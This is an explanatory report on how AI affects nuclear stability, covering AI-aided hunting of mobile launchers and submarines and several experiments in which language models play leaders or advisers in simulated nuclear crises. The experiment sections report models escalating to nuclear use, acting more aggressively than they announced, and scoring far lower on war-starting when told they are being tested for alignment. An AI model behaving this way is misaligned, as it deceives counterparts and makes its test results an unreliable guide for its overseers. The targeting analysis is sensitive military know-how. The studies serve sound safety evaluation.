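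Negotiators also face new problems because private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons, and because a model may be out of date before diplomats have finished defining it. New START expired in February 2026, so any agreement on software would have to begin without the treaty's limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons.

Fujimoto and Benz therefore see a role for confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. The planned incident channel is one such measure. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other, and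 would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command. A message explaining that a faulty program had put missile units on alert might prevent a war. But a government preparing a surprise attack would have reason to send the same message, so leaders are more likely to believe it if both sides have already reported smaller accidents to each other honestly.

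## AI and the search for hidden nuclear forces

After an unconfirmed missile warning, leaders can wait if enough of their own weapons would survive an attack. Russia and China carry some of their nuclear weapons on large trucks that move between hiding places, and both have missile submarines. The United Kingdom relies on submarines alone. AI could help an enemy find these weapons by combining clues that are too faint or too numerous for human analysts. Experts disagree about whether it could find enough of them to make a first strike tempting.

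### How launchers and submarines stay hidden

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained why mobile launchers are hard to track in a November 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Crews hide the launchers in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting, and move them in short bursts, often at night or under heavy cloud. An attacker has to track every launcher deep inside enemy territory, while each crew needs only a short gap in surveillance to disappear.

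A mobile missile launcher rarely travels alone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that a launcher needs guards with their own vehicles. Most countries also keep the warhead crew separate from the launch crew, to prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch. All these people have to communicate, and an enemy could follow them with drones, satellites, hacked security cameras or mobile phone cameras. A country could make its convoys smaller and quieter by keeping warheads on the missiles, but this would increase the risk of an accident.

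Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar almost completely. Searchers depend mainly on low-frequency sound, but the ocean distorts it, and noise from ships and waves drowns it out. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

Submarines have not always been so safe from detection. According to CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, American forces trailed Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their deployments from the early 1960s to the late 1970s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to reach the open Atlantic. A spy ring led by John Walker revealed to Moscow how easily the Americans could hear its submarines, and Moscow then obtained technology to make them quieter. A government can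 therefore be wrong about the safety of its submarines for years. Cote (2019) argues that the difficulty of hiding a submarine depends on whose it is, who is hunting it and where.

### What AI could add to the search

In the late 1980s, American researchers tried to automate part of the search for Soviet mobile missiles. Their project, described in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), aimed to turn reconnaissance data into targets for crewed B-2 bombers. The AI of that period was not capable of this. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition still had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles.

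Those searching for hidden nuclear forces now have far more data. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press lists radar satellites that follow moving targets, ground sensors that detect vibration, sound and radiation, and drones that can circle for long periods outside enemy airspace. Watching a base continuously shows how its missile units normally behave, which occasional photographs cannot do.

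In a hypothetical case, radar shows four vehicles leaving a garrison at night, a ground sensor registers one very heavy truck, and an aircraft intercepts a short radio message of a kind warhead crews often send. Each clue could have an innocent explanation, but software that combines them might narrow a launcher's probable location to two roads. Winter-Levy thinks this narrowing of the search area is AI's most important contribution, because an attacker would otherwise have to bombard a much larger area. He adds that engineers could train the software on photographs of the launchers that China parades through Beijing. But those launchers are uncovered and in daylight, so the software might still fail to recognise one under a net.

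For submarines, AI could combine sonar with magnetic sensors, which detect the disturbance from a steel hull, and with satellite radar, which might detect faint wakes on the surface. Better software could also extend the range of each sonar. Say that a navy wants to watch 10 million square miles of ocean with sensors that each hear a submarine 10 miles away. Ignoring gaps and overlaps, it would need:

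- at a range of 10 miles: 10,000,000 / (π × 10²) ≈ 32,000 sensors
- at a range of 15 miles: 10,000,000 / (π × 15²) ≈ 14,000 sensors

A 50 per cent gain in range would cut the number of sensors needed by more than half, but the navy would still have to build, power and protect 14,000 of them, some in waters where an enemy could sabotage them.

Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He concluded that only AI for passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, really improves detection, and only gradually. He found no meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that are survivable today, though this is less reassuring for a country whose submarines are already noisy.

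### From detection to a strike

Finding a launcher once is only the start of an attack, and each later step can fail.

| Step | What the attacker must do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice a possible launcher | Cloud, netting or a gap between satellite passes hides it |
| Identification | Tell it from a lorry or a decoy | The software has never seen this kind of disguise |
| Tracking | Keep it in view | It enters a tunnel, or jamming cuts the data link |
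| Approval | Get an order from a leader | The leader hesitates or asks for more evidence |
| Strike | Hit the place where it is now | It moves while the weapon is in flight |
| Assessment | Confirm that it is destroyed | The wreck was a decoy |

Time works against the attacker throughout. Take a launcher that drives off at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction just after a satellite has seen it. Processing the image takes 10 minutes, approval takes 10 and the missile's flight takes 10. The area in which the launcher could be is then:

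- after all 30 minutes: π × 20² ≈ 1,260 square kilometres
- with instant processing, after 20 minutes: π × 13.3² ≈ 560 square kilometres
- with instant processing and approval, after 10 minutes: π × 6.7² ≈ 140 square kilometres

The real search areas would be smaller if the launcher had to stay on roads. AI that removed the processing delay would more than halve the area, and cutting the approval time as well would shrink the remaining area by three-quarters. A military that wants to hit mobile launchers therefore has a strong reason to hurry the person who approves the strike.

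Continuous tracking would help most if the attacking missile could correct its course in flight. Press writes that American nuclear weapons generally don't rely on outside signals for guidance, partly because an enemy could interfere with the signals or use the link to corrupt the weapon. If a launcher moves after a missile without such guidance takes off, it may therefore escape, even if a satellite is still tracking the launcher.

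Geist and Lohn used a model developed at RAND to estimate how many weapons an attacker would need. If the warheads took ten minutes to arrive, the attacker would need three 475-kiloton submarine-launched warheads, or five 100-kiloton warheads, to cover one launcher. Attacking 100 launchers would take 300 of the larger warheads, plus three more for every decoy the attacker could not rule out.

An attacker firing accurate nuclear cruise missiles from nearby would need only one or two warheads to destroy each launcher. Conventional weapons might also work if they could arrive within a few minutes. But the attacker would have to station these weapons close to the launchers, and the chance to use them might last only minutes. The other side would probably notice the weapons arriving around its borders, and might conclude that it had to use its own missiles or lose them.

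### How many launchers would survive

If an attack on a country's 100 mobile launchers destroys each one independently with probability d, an average of 100 × (1 − d) launchers survive, and the chance that none survive is d^100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 10 | 0.003 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 37 per cent |
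| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 | 90 per cent |

Destroying 90 of an enemy's 100 nuclear missile launchers would be a major success by the standards of conventional war, but the enemy could still fire back with about ten missiles. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each launcher.

High success rates against launchers are hard to reach because an attack fails if any one of its steps fails. If detection, identification, tracking and the strike each succeed 99 per cent of the time, the chance of destroying one launcher is 0.99^4, or about 96 per cent. In an attack on 100 launchers, four would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them would be about 2 per cent.

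These figures change sharply if the launchers share a weakness or the attacker's system has one fault that affects every target. Imagine that the attacker's software works perfectly unless the defender has switched to a new kind of netting, in which case it finds nothing. If the chance of new netting is 1 per cent, the average number of survivors is still one:

- 99 per cent of the time: no launchers survive
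- 1 per cent of the time: all 100 survive

The chance of a completely successful attack has risen from 37 to 99 per cent, although the average hasn't changed. The attacker also faces a small chance of total failure, and might not know how small. Winter-Levy points out that nobody can rehearse a strike against all of an enemy's submarines at once, and the same is true of launchers. An attacker who trusted the 99 per cent figure would be relying largely on simulations.

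Shared weaknesses also hurt the defender. If every convoy uses the same radio procedure, an enemy who learns to recognise it can find them all. Mixing routes, equipment and types of weapon makes it more likely that some will survive.

Submarines provide much of that variety. If the country in the example also has four submarines at sea, and the attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of sinking each, the chance of destroying every launcher and submarine is 0.37 × 0.9^4, or about 24 per cent. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one would probably not achieve any meaningful victory.

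### Why an unreliable capability can still frighten a rival

If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one missile survives to hit back and a 37 per cent chance that the defender loses all its launchers. Both sides can find those odds horrifying. The defender also has to guess the attacker's success rate, and a cautious government may assume that secret American software is better than it is.

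Acton notes that such fears can be dangerous whether or not they are technically justified. Geist and Lohn add that a tracking system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. It can frighten the defender into firing early or building more weapons without giving the attacker a reliable way to stop either.

Russia's behaviour suggests that such fears affect policy. According to Geist and Lohn, Russian leaders believed around 2000 that mobile missiles would keep their nuclear force safe, and planned to scrap their large silo-based missiles. They seem to have changed their plans because they worried about American threats to the mobile missiles. They invested in a new heavy silo-based missile, the Sarmat, and leaned towards launching during an attack instead of waiting to retaliate. They also began developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone to get around American defences.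 AI was only one of their worries, along with missile defence and more accurate weapons, so it is unclear from these decisions how much AI alone contributed.

A state could also use such fears to coerce others. In a crisis, a government that thinks its missiles may be vulnerable might back down without fighting, which gives its rival a reason to exaggerate what its software can do. But that government might instead put its forces on alert.

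### What the PLA wants to detect

China hides its own nuclear forces and also searches for those of other countries. Some of the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues collected were for AI that would recognise submarines by their sound, improve weak sonar signals or help torpedoes home in on a target. Others were for three-dimensional images of small underwater objects, made by combining data from several sensors.

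The PLA also wanted to map what the ocean normally looks and sounds like. It asked for systems to record background noise, measure salinity and predict underwater temperatures, which bend sound and can hide a submarine. It also requested a "global underwater marine environment dynamic analysis system" that would use satellite readings of the sea's height and temperature. For surface ships, it wanted software to combine data from several sensors and learn the usual patterns of sea traffic.

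Fishing fleets and climate researchers use much of the same information, and some of the documents did not mention AI. Probasco and colleagues link the requests mainly to American submarines that might fight over Taiwan. Software that detects an attack submarine in the shallow seas near China's coast might not detect a missile submarine in the open Pacific.

The requests concerning space were for ways to calculate satellites' orbits, detect unusual movements and predict what each satellite can do. Some of the "algorithms" may have been ordinary orbital mechanics. These tools could strengthen or weaken stability. If the PLA knows when American satellites pass overhead, it can move its launchers between passes, but it could also use the information to attack the satellites, including those that warn of missile launches.

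Probasco and colleagues have no information about how well any of these systems performed in tests. A persuasive test would report how far away and how quiet the submarine was, how much noise was in the water and how often the software raised a false alarm, but the requests include none of these results.

The Washington Times (2023) reported that China already had undersea surveillance networks in the South China Sea and near Taiwan to detect and target submarines and to create protected areas for its own. Clark and Walton, of the Hudson Institute, expect long-range active sonar, which sends out sound and detects the echoes, to force American submarines to rely more on jamming and deception. A network that keeps American attack submarines away from Chinese missile submarines could strengthen China's second-strike force. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, writes more generally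 that the same technologies can protect missile submarines or threaten them.

### Whether better sensing erodes deterrence

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is undermining how states protect their nuclear weapons. Their evidence is clearest for weapons in silos. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary of the article, they estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo has risen from 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent today. Hidden weapons matter more as silos become less safe.

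Lieber and Press have no similar figure for hidden weapons. They argue from the growing number and quality of sensors, and acknowledge that finding mobile forces remains a major challenge. They recommend that the United States improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and avoid cutting its own arsenal. The survival calculation supports their concern about small arsenals. If an attack had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, cutting 100 launchers to 50 would raise the chance that none survive from 37 to 61 per cent, while increasing them to 300 would lower it to 5 per cent. But if every government followed this advice, they would enter an arms race.

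Experts at RAND's three workshops in May and June 2017 disagreed about whether AI could enable a state to track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. At the second, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included a leading expert on AI systems that generate fakes, replied that most machine learning is inherently easy to fool. Participants at the third workshop suggested attacking the sensors and communications instead of the AI. The discussions were small and predate the present generation of AI, so they are more useful for their arguments than as a forecast of what the software can do.

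Winter-Levy and Lalwani think defenders have cheap ways to preserve their ability to retaliate. They can cover stretches of road with netting, drive their launchers faster, build dummy launchers and jam signals. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. In a crisis, a state could also destroy satellites to open gaps in surveillance, though its rival might take this as the start of a nuclear attack.

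Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine", which would help deterrence to hold. A defender could use its own AI to find out which fake heat patterns, radio messages and truck movements look most convincing.

Press responds that AI is good at finding subtle patterns in noise and will get better with more data. He also notes that even sceptics accept that operators of nuclear forces will be less confident that their weapons can survive. This second point is a strong reason to expect governments to be afraid, because they can't check whether their decoys are fooling the enemy. But it is weaker evidence that their launchers won't survive, since decoys can protect launchers even if their owner doubts it.

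This argument rests on a disagreement about whether the contest between hiding and finding nuclear forces favours one side. The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example* describes some experts who believe that better sensors and more accurate missiles will inevitably make weapons harder to protect, and others who think that even small arsenals can survive with sensible investment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats mobile missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other. If so, the advantage may shift from one decade to the next, as it did for Soviet submarines.

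A sudden advance could leave the defender no time to respond. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) warns that a country with a large lead in AI could upset mutual deterrence. Winter-Levy accepts that temporary windows of vulnerability are possible. Rapid progress in software would probably threaten launchers first, because satellites and aircraft already collect more data on them than analysts can study. Submarines are better protected from such a breakthrough, because software can't recover a sound that no sensor picked up, and a navy would need years to fill an ocean with sensors.

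### A present threat or a feared one

The public evidence points mainly to a fear of losing hidden nuclear forces, at least among the largest nuclear powers. Lieber and Press rely on trends and unclassified models, and Geist and Lohn on workshops and a model. None of this evidence comes from a trial in which AI followed all of a country's launchers or submarines for days while their crews tried to escape. Secret systems may be better than publicly known ones, as American submarine tracking was in the Cold War, but they would still have to work against nearly every weapon at once.

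A country with a few launchers and no quiet submarines has more reason to worry, because an attacker might be able to watch all its bases continuously and have enough warheads to cover every possible hiding place. Geist and Lohn write that the United States is interested in tracking the launchers of a minor nuclear power, and that Russia and China fear the same technology could later threaten their own. Even a programme aimed only at North Korea could therefore lead China to build more missiles.

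Winter-Levy and Lalwani warned in an interview with Rodriguez that AI could encourage arms races, riskier postures and dangerously short response times even if deterrence survives. A government that fears for its launchers might send them out of their garrisons early in a crisis, with warheads mounted and local commanders already authorized to fire. The launchers would be harder to destroy, but an accident or a mistaken order would be more likely to start a war.

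Geist and Lohn suggest that governments could agree not to station weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of mobile launchers. Inspectors could more easily look for cruise missiles near a border than check what a targeting program can do. The added distance would also lengthen the missiles' flight, giving each launcher more time to move even if the software had found it.

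## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If a government fears for its hidden missiles, its staff might ask a language model what a rival will do next. Researchers have tested models in simulated crises, but the results depend heavily on the design of the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear launch in at least 93 per cent of runs under every condition of one experiment, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers in another.

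### The experiments of 2024

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, all versions of GPT, Claude or Llama, by having copies of one model at a time play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and the researchers scored each action from −2 to 60 (Elbaum and Panter, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five models escalated, even when the game began without a conflict.

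The model that escalated most was a version of GPT-4 trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and its developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Fujimoto and Benz note that peaceful actions still outnumbered escalatory ones and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China. Later summaries differ on the result. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) says only that models can be more aggressive and that their answers shift with the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether the experts would have been slower than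 the models to launch nuclear weapons.

### Two leaders and thirty options

In February 2026 Payne, a researcher at King's College London, published the most detailed study so far. He had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

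In each turn, the model first assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty, then predicted the opponent's next action, and finally chose a signal (what it announced) and an action (what it did), which could differ. Both sides acted at the same time, and each could see how closely the other's recent actions had matched its signals.

The models chose from 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the capital and population centres. A full-scale conventional assault scored 80, a limited nuclear strike on a military target 450 and a threat against major cities 850. The models were given descriptions of the options but not the scores. To simulate accidents, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing an action at the nuclear levels with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

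| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins over other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins over other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| All-out nuclear attack | Never | Twice, both through accidents | Once, by choice |
| Actions that matched its signals | 72% | 75% | 50% |

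At least one side reached 450 or higher in 95 per cent of the games. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but the category also includes the options at 850 and 950, which are threats. Three times, a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with nuclear use may be somewhat below 95 per cent.

No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

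Claude usually did what it announced at low levels of escalation, but it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time at middle levels and 60 per cent at high ones. Gemini was unpredictable throughout, and chose an all-out attack by the fourth turn of a game in which each side had been told that the other was about to strike.

### The end of one game

GPT-5.2 and Gemini played opposing leaders in a game, and each read that the other side meant to overthrow its government. The game would end after 20 turns, and the side with more territory would win. In turn 13, GPT-5.2 wrote that the existential framing and time pressure might bias its assessments towards the worst case.

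In turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175), and did so. In turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat (350) but ordered only a conventional assault (80). Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and predicted an all-out conventional effort (100) for turn 19.

GPT-5.2 was behind on territory, with one turn left after this one. It announced and chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes (725), which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then raised the action by three steps, the maximum, to an all-out attack on the capital and population centres, which ended the game. Payne writes in some passages of the paper that GPT-5.2 chose the all-out attack, but Payne's fuller account shows that it did not.

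Payne interprets this as GPT-5.2 exploiting a reputation for restraint, but GPT-5.2's signal on the last turn was accurate. According to his appendix, each side sees the other's signal only on the following turn, so Gemini could not have acted on the warning. A real government could have delivered the warning before the strike.

### What the deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. It reached 450 in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

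The sample is small, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the wins. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, and all six had deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, the probability of this would be:

- ways to place six wins among the eight deadline games / ways to place them among all twelve = 28 / 924 ≈ 3 per cent

However, the deadline may not be the cause, because some of Payne's scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming instructions. One scenario stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another stated that "all options must be considered" if the alternative was national annihilation. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to run each scenario with and without a deadline.

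These deadlines set the turn on which a loss became final, and didn't reduce the time the models had to think. In Ellsberg's calculation, a government that expects heavy losses even without nuclear war needs less provocation to strike. GPT-5.2's behaviour fits that, so it may be a normal response to the incentives in the game. Even so, anyone who had concluded from calmer games that the model was safe would have been misled.

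### What the rules rewarded

The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that made a concession would normally lose territory, so it is less surprising that no model made one.

The game also lacked an effective second-strike force. Both sides lost if they chose an all-out attack on the same turn, but if only one did, it could win outright before the other had another turn. In Ellsberg's terms, the loss from striking first (L1) could fall almost to zero. Real leaders must expect retaliation from submarines the next day. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether the threat of retaliation would deter a model.

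The differences between models are better evidence, because all the models played by the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When Claude played itself, it used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. So a government that replaced one model with another could receive very different advice even if it kept the same instructions.

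The games also produced the kind of misunderstanding that worries students of crisis stability. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and opponents generally treated them as deliberate. The instructions prompted models to consider revealing accidents, but none ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, tested models as advisers. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern a nuclear crisis, 25 concern arms control, 25 concern whether to acquire nuclear weapons, and 25 concern how to stop another state from acquiring them. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to eight models, five times each, which produced about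 380,000 answers.

In the crisis scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. There is no right answer, so the benchmark measures how often a model picks each option. A model choosing at random would pick one of the two nuclear options 40 per cent of the time. The tested models picked them less often, from 8 per cent of the time for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, from Zhipu AI. Nearly all of these answers were nuclear threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

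On average, models recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for only three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

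Consistency was poor. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, the chance that staff see that advice at least once is:

- if they ask once: 20 per cent
- if they ask five times: 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 per cent

An adviser who wanted a tougher policy could keep asking until the model agreed, and show a superior only the last answer.

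Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers in the crisis scenarios, but it recommended both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model. Restraint in a crisis also didn't carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

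### Why the same model gives different results

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a more extreme problem. Each model advised the only nuclear-armed side in a game, on the last turn, after that side had armed its weapons. A launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation, and the instructions never mentioned civilians. GPT-5.2 has now taken part in three such tests.

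| Experiment | Its role | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader facing a nuclear rival | Reached 450 in 17% of games without a deadline and 100% with one |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser in 76 varied crises | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Adviser to the only nuclear power | Recommended launch in 100% of runs in English |

Part of the gap comes from counting games in one case and single answers in another. The two sides in Payne's study made 658 decisions, an average of about 31 a game. If each decision had the same independent chance of being nuclear, the chance of at least one in a game would be:

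- at 2 per cent per decision: 1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47 per cent
- at 10 per cent per decision: 1 − 0.9^31 ≈ 96 per cent

A choice that looks rare in a benchmark can therefore become common in a long crisis.

Touchent also found that launch rates could depend on language. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a second test, he used the same English prompt but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent in Japanese. The apparently neutral instruction to reason at length in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent, a larger effect than that of any threatening sentence in the benchmark. Five of the nine models showed no language effect, mostly because they launched almost every time in every language.

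The newer experiments repeat two findings from 2024, that models often escalate and that small changes in wording alter their answers. They partly contradict a third, from Rivera's team, which found no reliable pattern in the escalation. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini each behaved in a recognisable way, at least until a deadline approached, but twenty-one games are too few to show how stable those patterns are.

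People also escalate in war games, and some of the human groups in the games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite launched a nuclear attack. Their choices aren't directly comparable with a model's because the rules were different. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios and recommend collecting some.

### A model as leader and as adviser

Payne's models played leaders, as Rivera's did. A model in that role makes choices that take effect at once and shape the next turn, so one aggressive choice can lead to another. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, have promised in some form to keep people in control of those decisions.

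A leader can reject a model's recommendation, so the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat probably overstates how often a threat would follow. But staff are more likely to ask a model what a rival intends than whether to launch, and a wrong forecast can make a strike look prudent even if the model never recommends one.

The models' predictions in Payne's games are therefore more relevant to advisory use than their launches. Gemini overestimated its opponents' next action by 55 points on average, which would tend to raise what Ellsberg calls p, the estimated chance of attack. GPT-5.2 underestimated them by 43 points, and 11 per cent of its predictions were too low by 200 points or more. Claude had almost no average bias, but it too failed to predict GPT-5.2's escalation near a deadline. A leader who relied on such forecasts could overestimate or underestimate the danger, depending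 on the model.

### Can testing correct the tendencies?

Fujimoto and Benz argue that no current method can verify whether an advanced model used by a military will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. The inconsistent answers in the benchmark support their caution, because a staff that gets a different recommendation each time it asks has little basis for trusting any of them.

Elbaum and Panter reply that calls to restrict the models are premature because users can correct the problem easily. They repeated the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small open model chosen because they expected it to escalate readily. They tried lowering its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and adding a short instruction to think about de-escalation before acting.

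- original settings: average escalation score 6.37
- lowest temperature: 3.33, a fall of 48 per cent
- de-escalation instruction: 2.76, a fall of 57 per cent

With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per country per game to none, a drop of about six across eight countries and ten games. This is good evidence that a model's tendency to escalate isn't fixed.

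This result is weaker evidence that the advice improved, because Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four against other models, which kept advancing because they predicted no response. A government needs an adviser that can predict whether restraint will calm an opponent or invite an attack.

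A model may also behave better in a test than in use. Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a leader deciding whether to start a war, with no mention of nuclear weapons, in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both newer than any model in the nuclear experiments. Their willingness to start the war averaged 20.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3 and every model's score dropped. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 27 to almost zero.

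The sentence also changed which factor most influenced the decision. The probability of success had the largest influence for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest influence for 12 with it. The models may have taken the sentence as an instruction to be humane, and Chupilkin doesn't claim that they were deceiving anyone. Either way, a military that tests a model under one set of instructions and uses it under another can't assume that the test results still apply.

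Testing can therefore reveal dangerous tendencies more reliably than it can confirm that they are gone. An armed force could use tests to reject the worst models and settings, but it would need to test the whole system as its staff would use it, with deadlines, real documents and repeated questions, and test it again after every update.

### An experiment with human teams

A better experiment would measure whether people make different decisions when a model advises them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) provides a design to follow, though its setting was much calmer. Participants decided how they would divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. About 150 were randomly assigned to discuss the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, about 150 to discuss it with another person and about 150 to decide alone. Participants preferred the model's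 advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave.

Researchers could give teams of officers and officials the same simulated nuclear crisis, and randomly assign each team a language model, a human expert or no adviser. The scenario might include a false warning that a careful team could detect from the original reports. Each team would estimate the chance of an attack before and after receiving advice. The researchers would also record each team's most forceful action, how long it took to decide and whether it opened the original reports, which would help reveal automation bias. Some teams should get a model instructed to favour restraint and others a model without that instruction, to separate the effect of having a model from the effect of its recommendations.

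The main obstacle is size. If 10 per cent of teams without an adviser threatened nuclear use, and the researchers wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 20 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need roughly:

- teams per group = 7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 196

Three groups of four-person teams would require about 2,350 people, ten times as many as the 236 cadets in the West Point study of automation bias. Comparing the teams' estimates of the chance of attack would require fewer people, because each team would give one estimate before the advice and one after.

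The participants in every group would still know that nobody could die, so a clear difference between the groups would be evidence of the advice's effect.

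## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, clashed over who decides what an armed force may do with a language model. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government responded by trying to shut the company out of federal work. Each side has since won in one court, and the litigation was still under way in late November.

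### The agreements of 2025

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out a history that the two sides largely accept. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

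OpenAI, Google and xAI also received agreements that month. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice study, reports that all four companies were to build prototype AI agents for "a variety of mission areas".

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had not previously treated these bans as a security risk.

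### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans.

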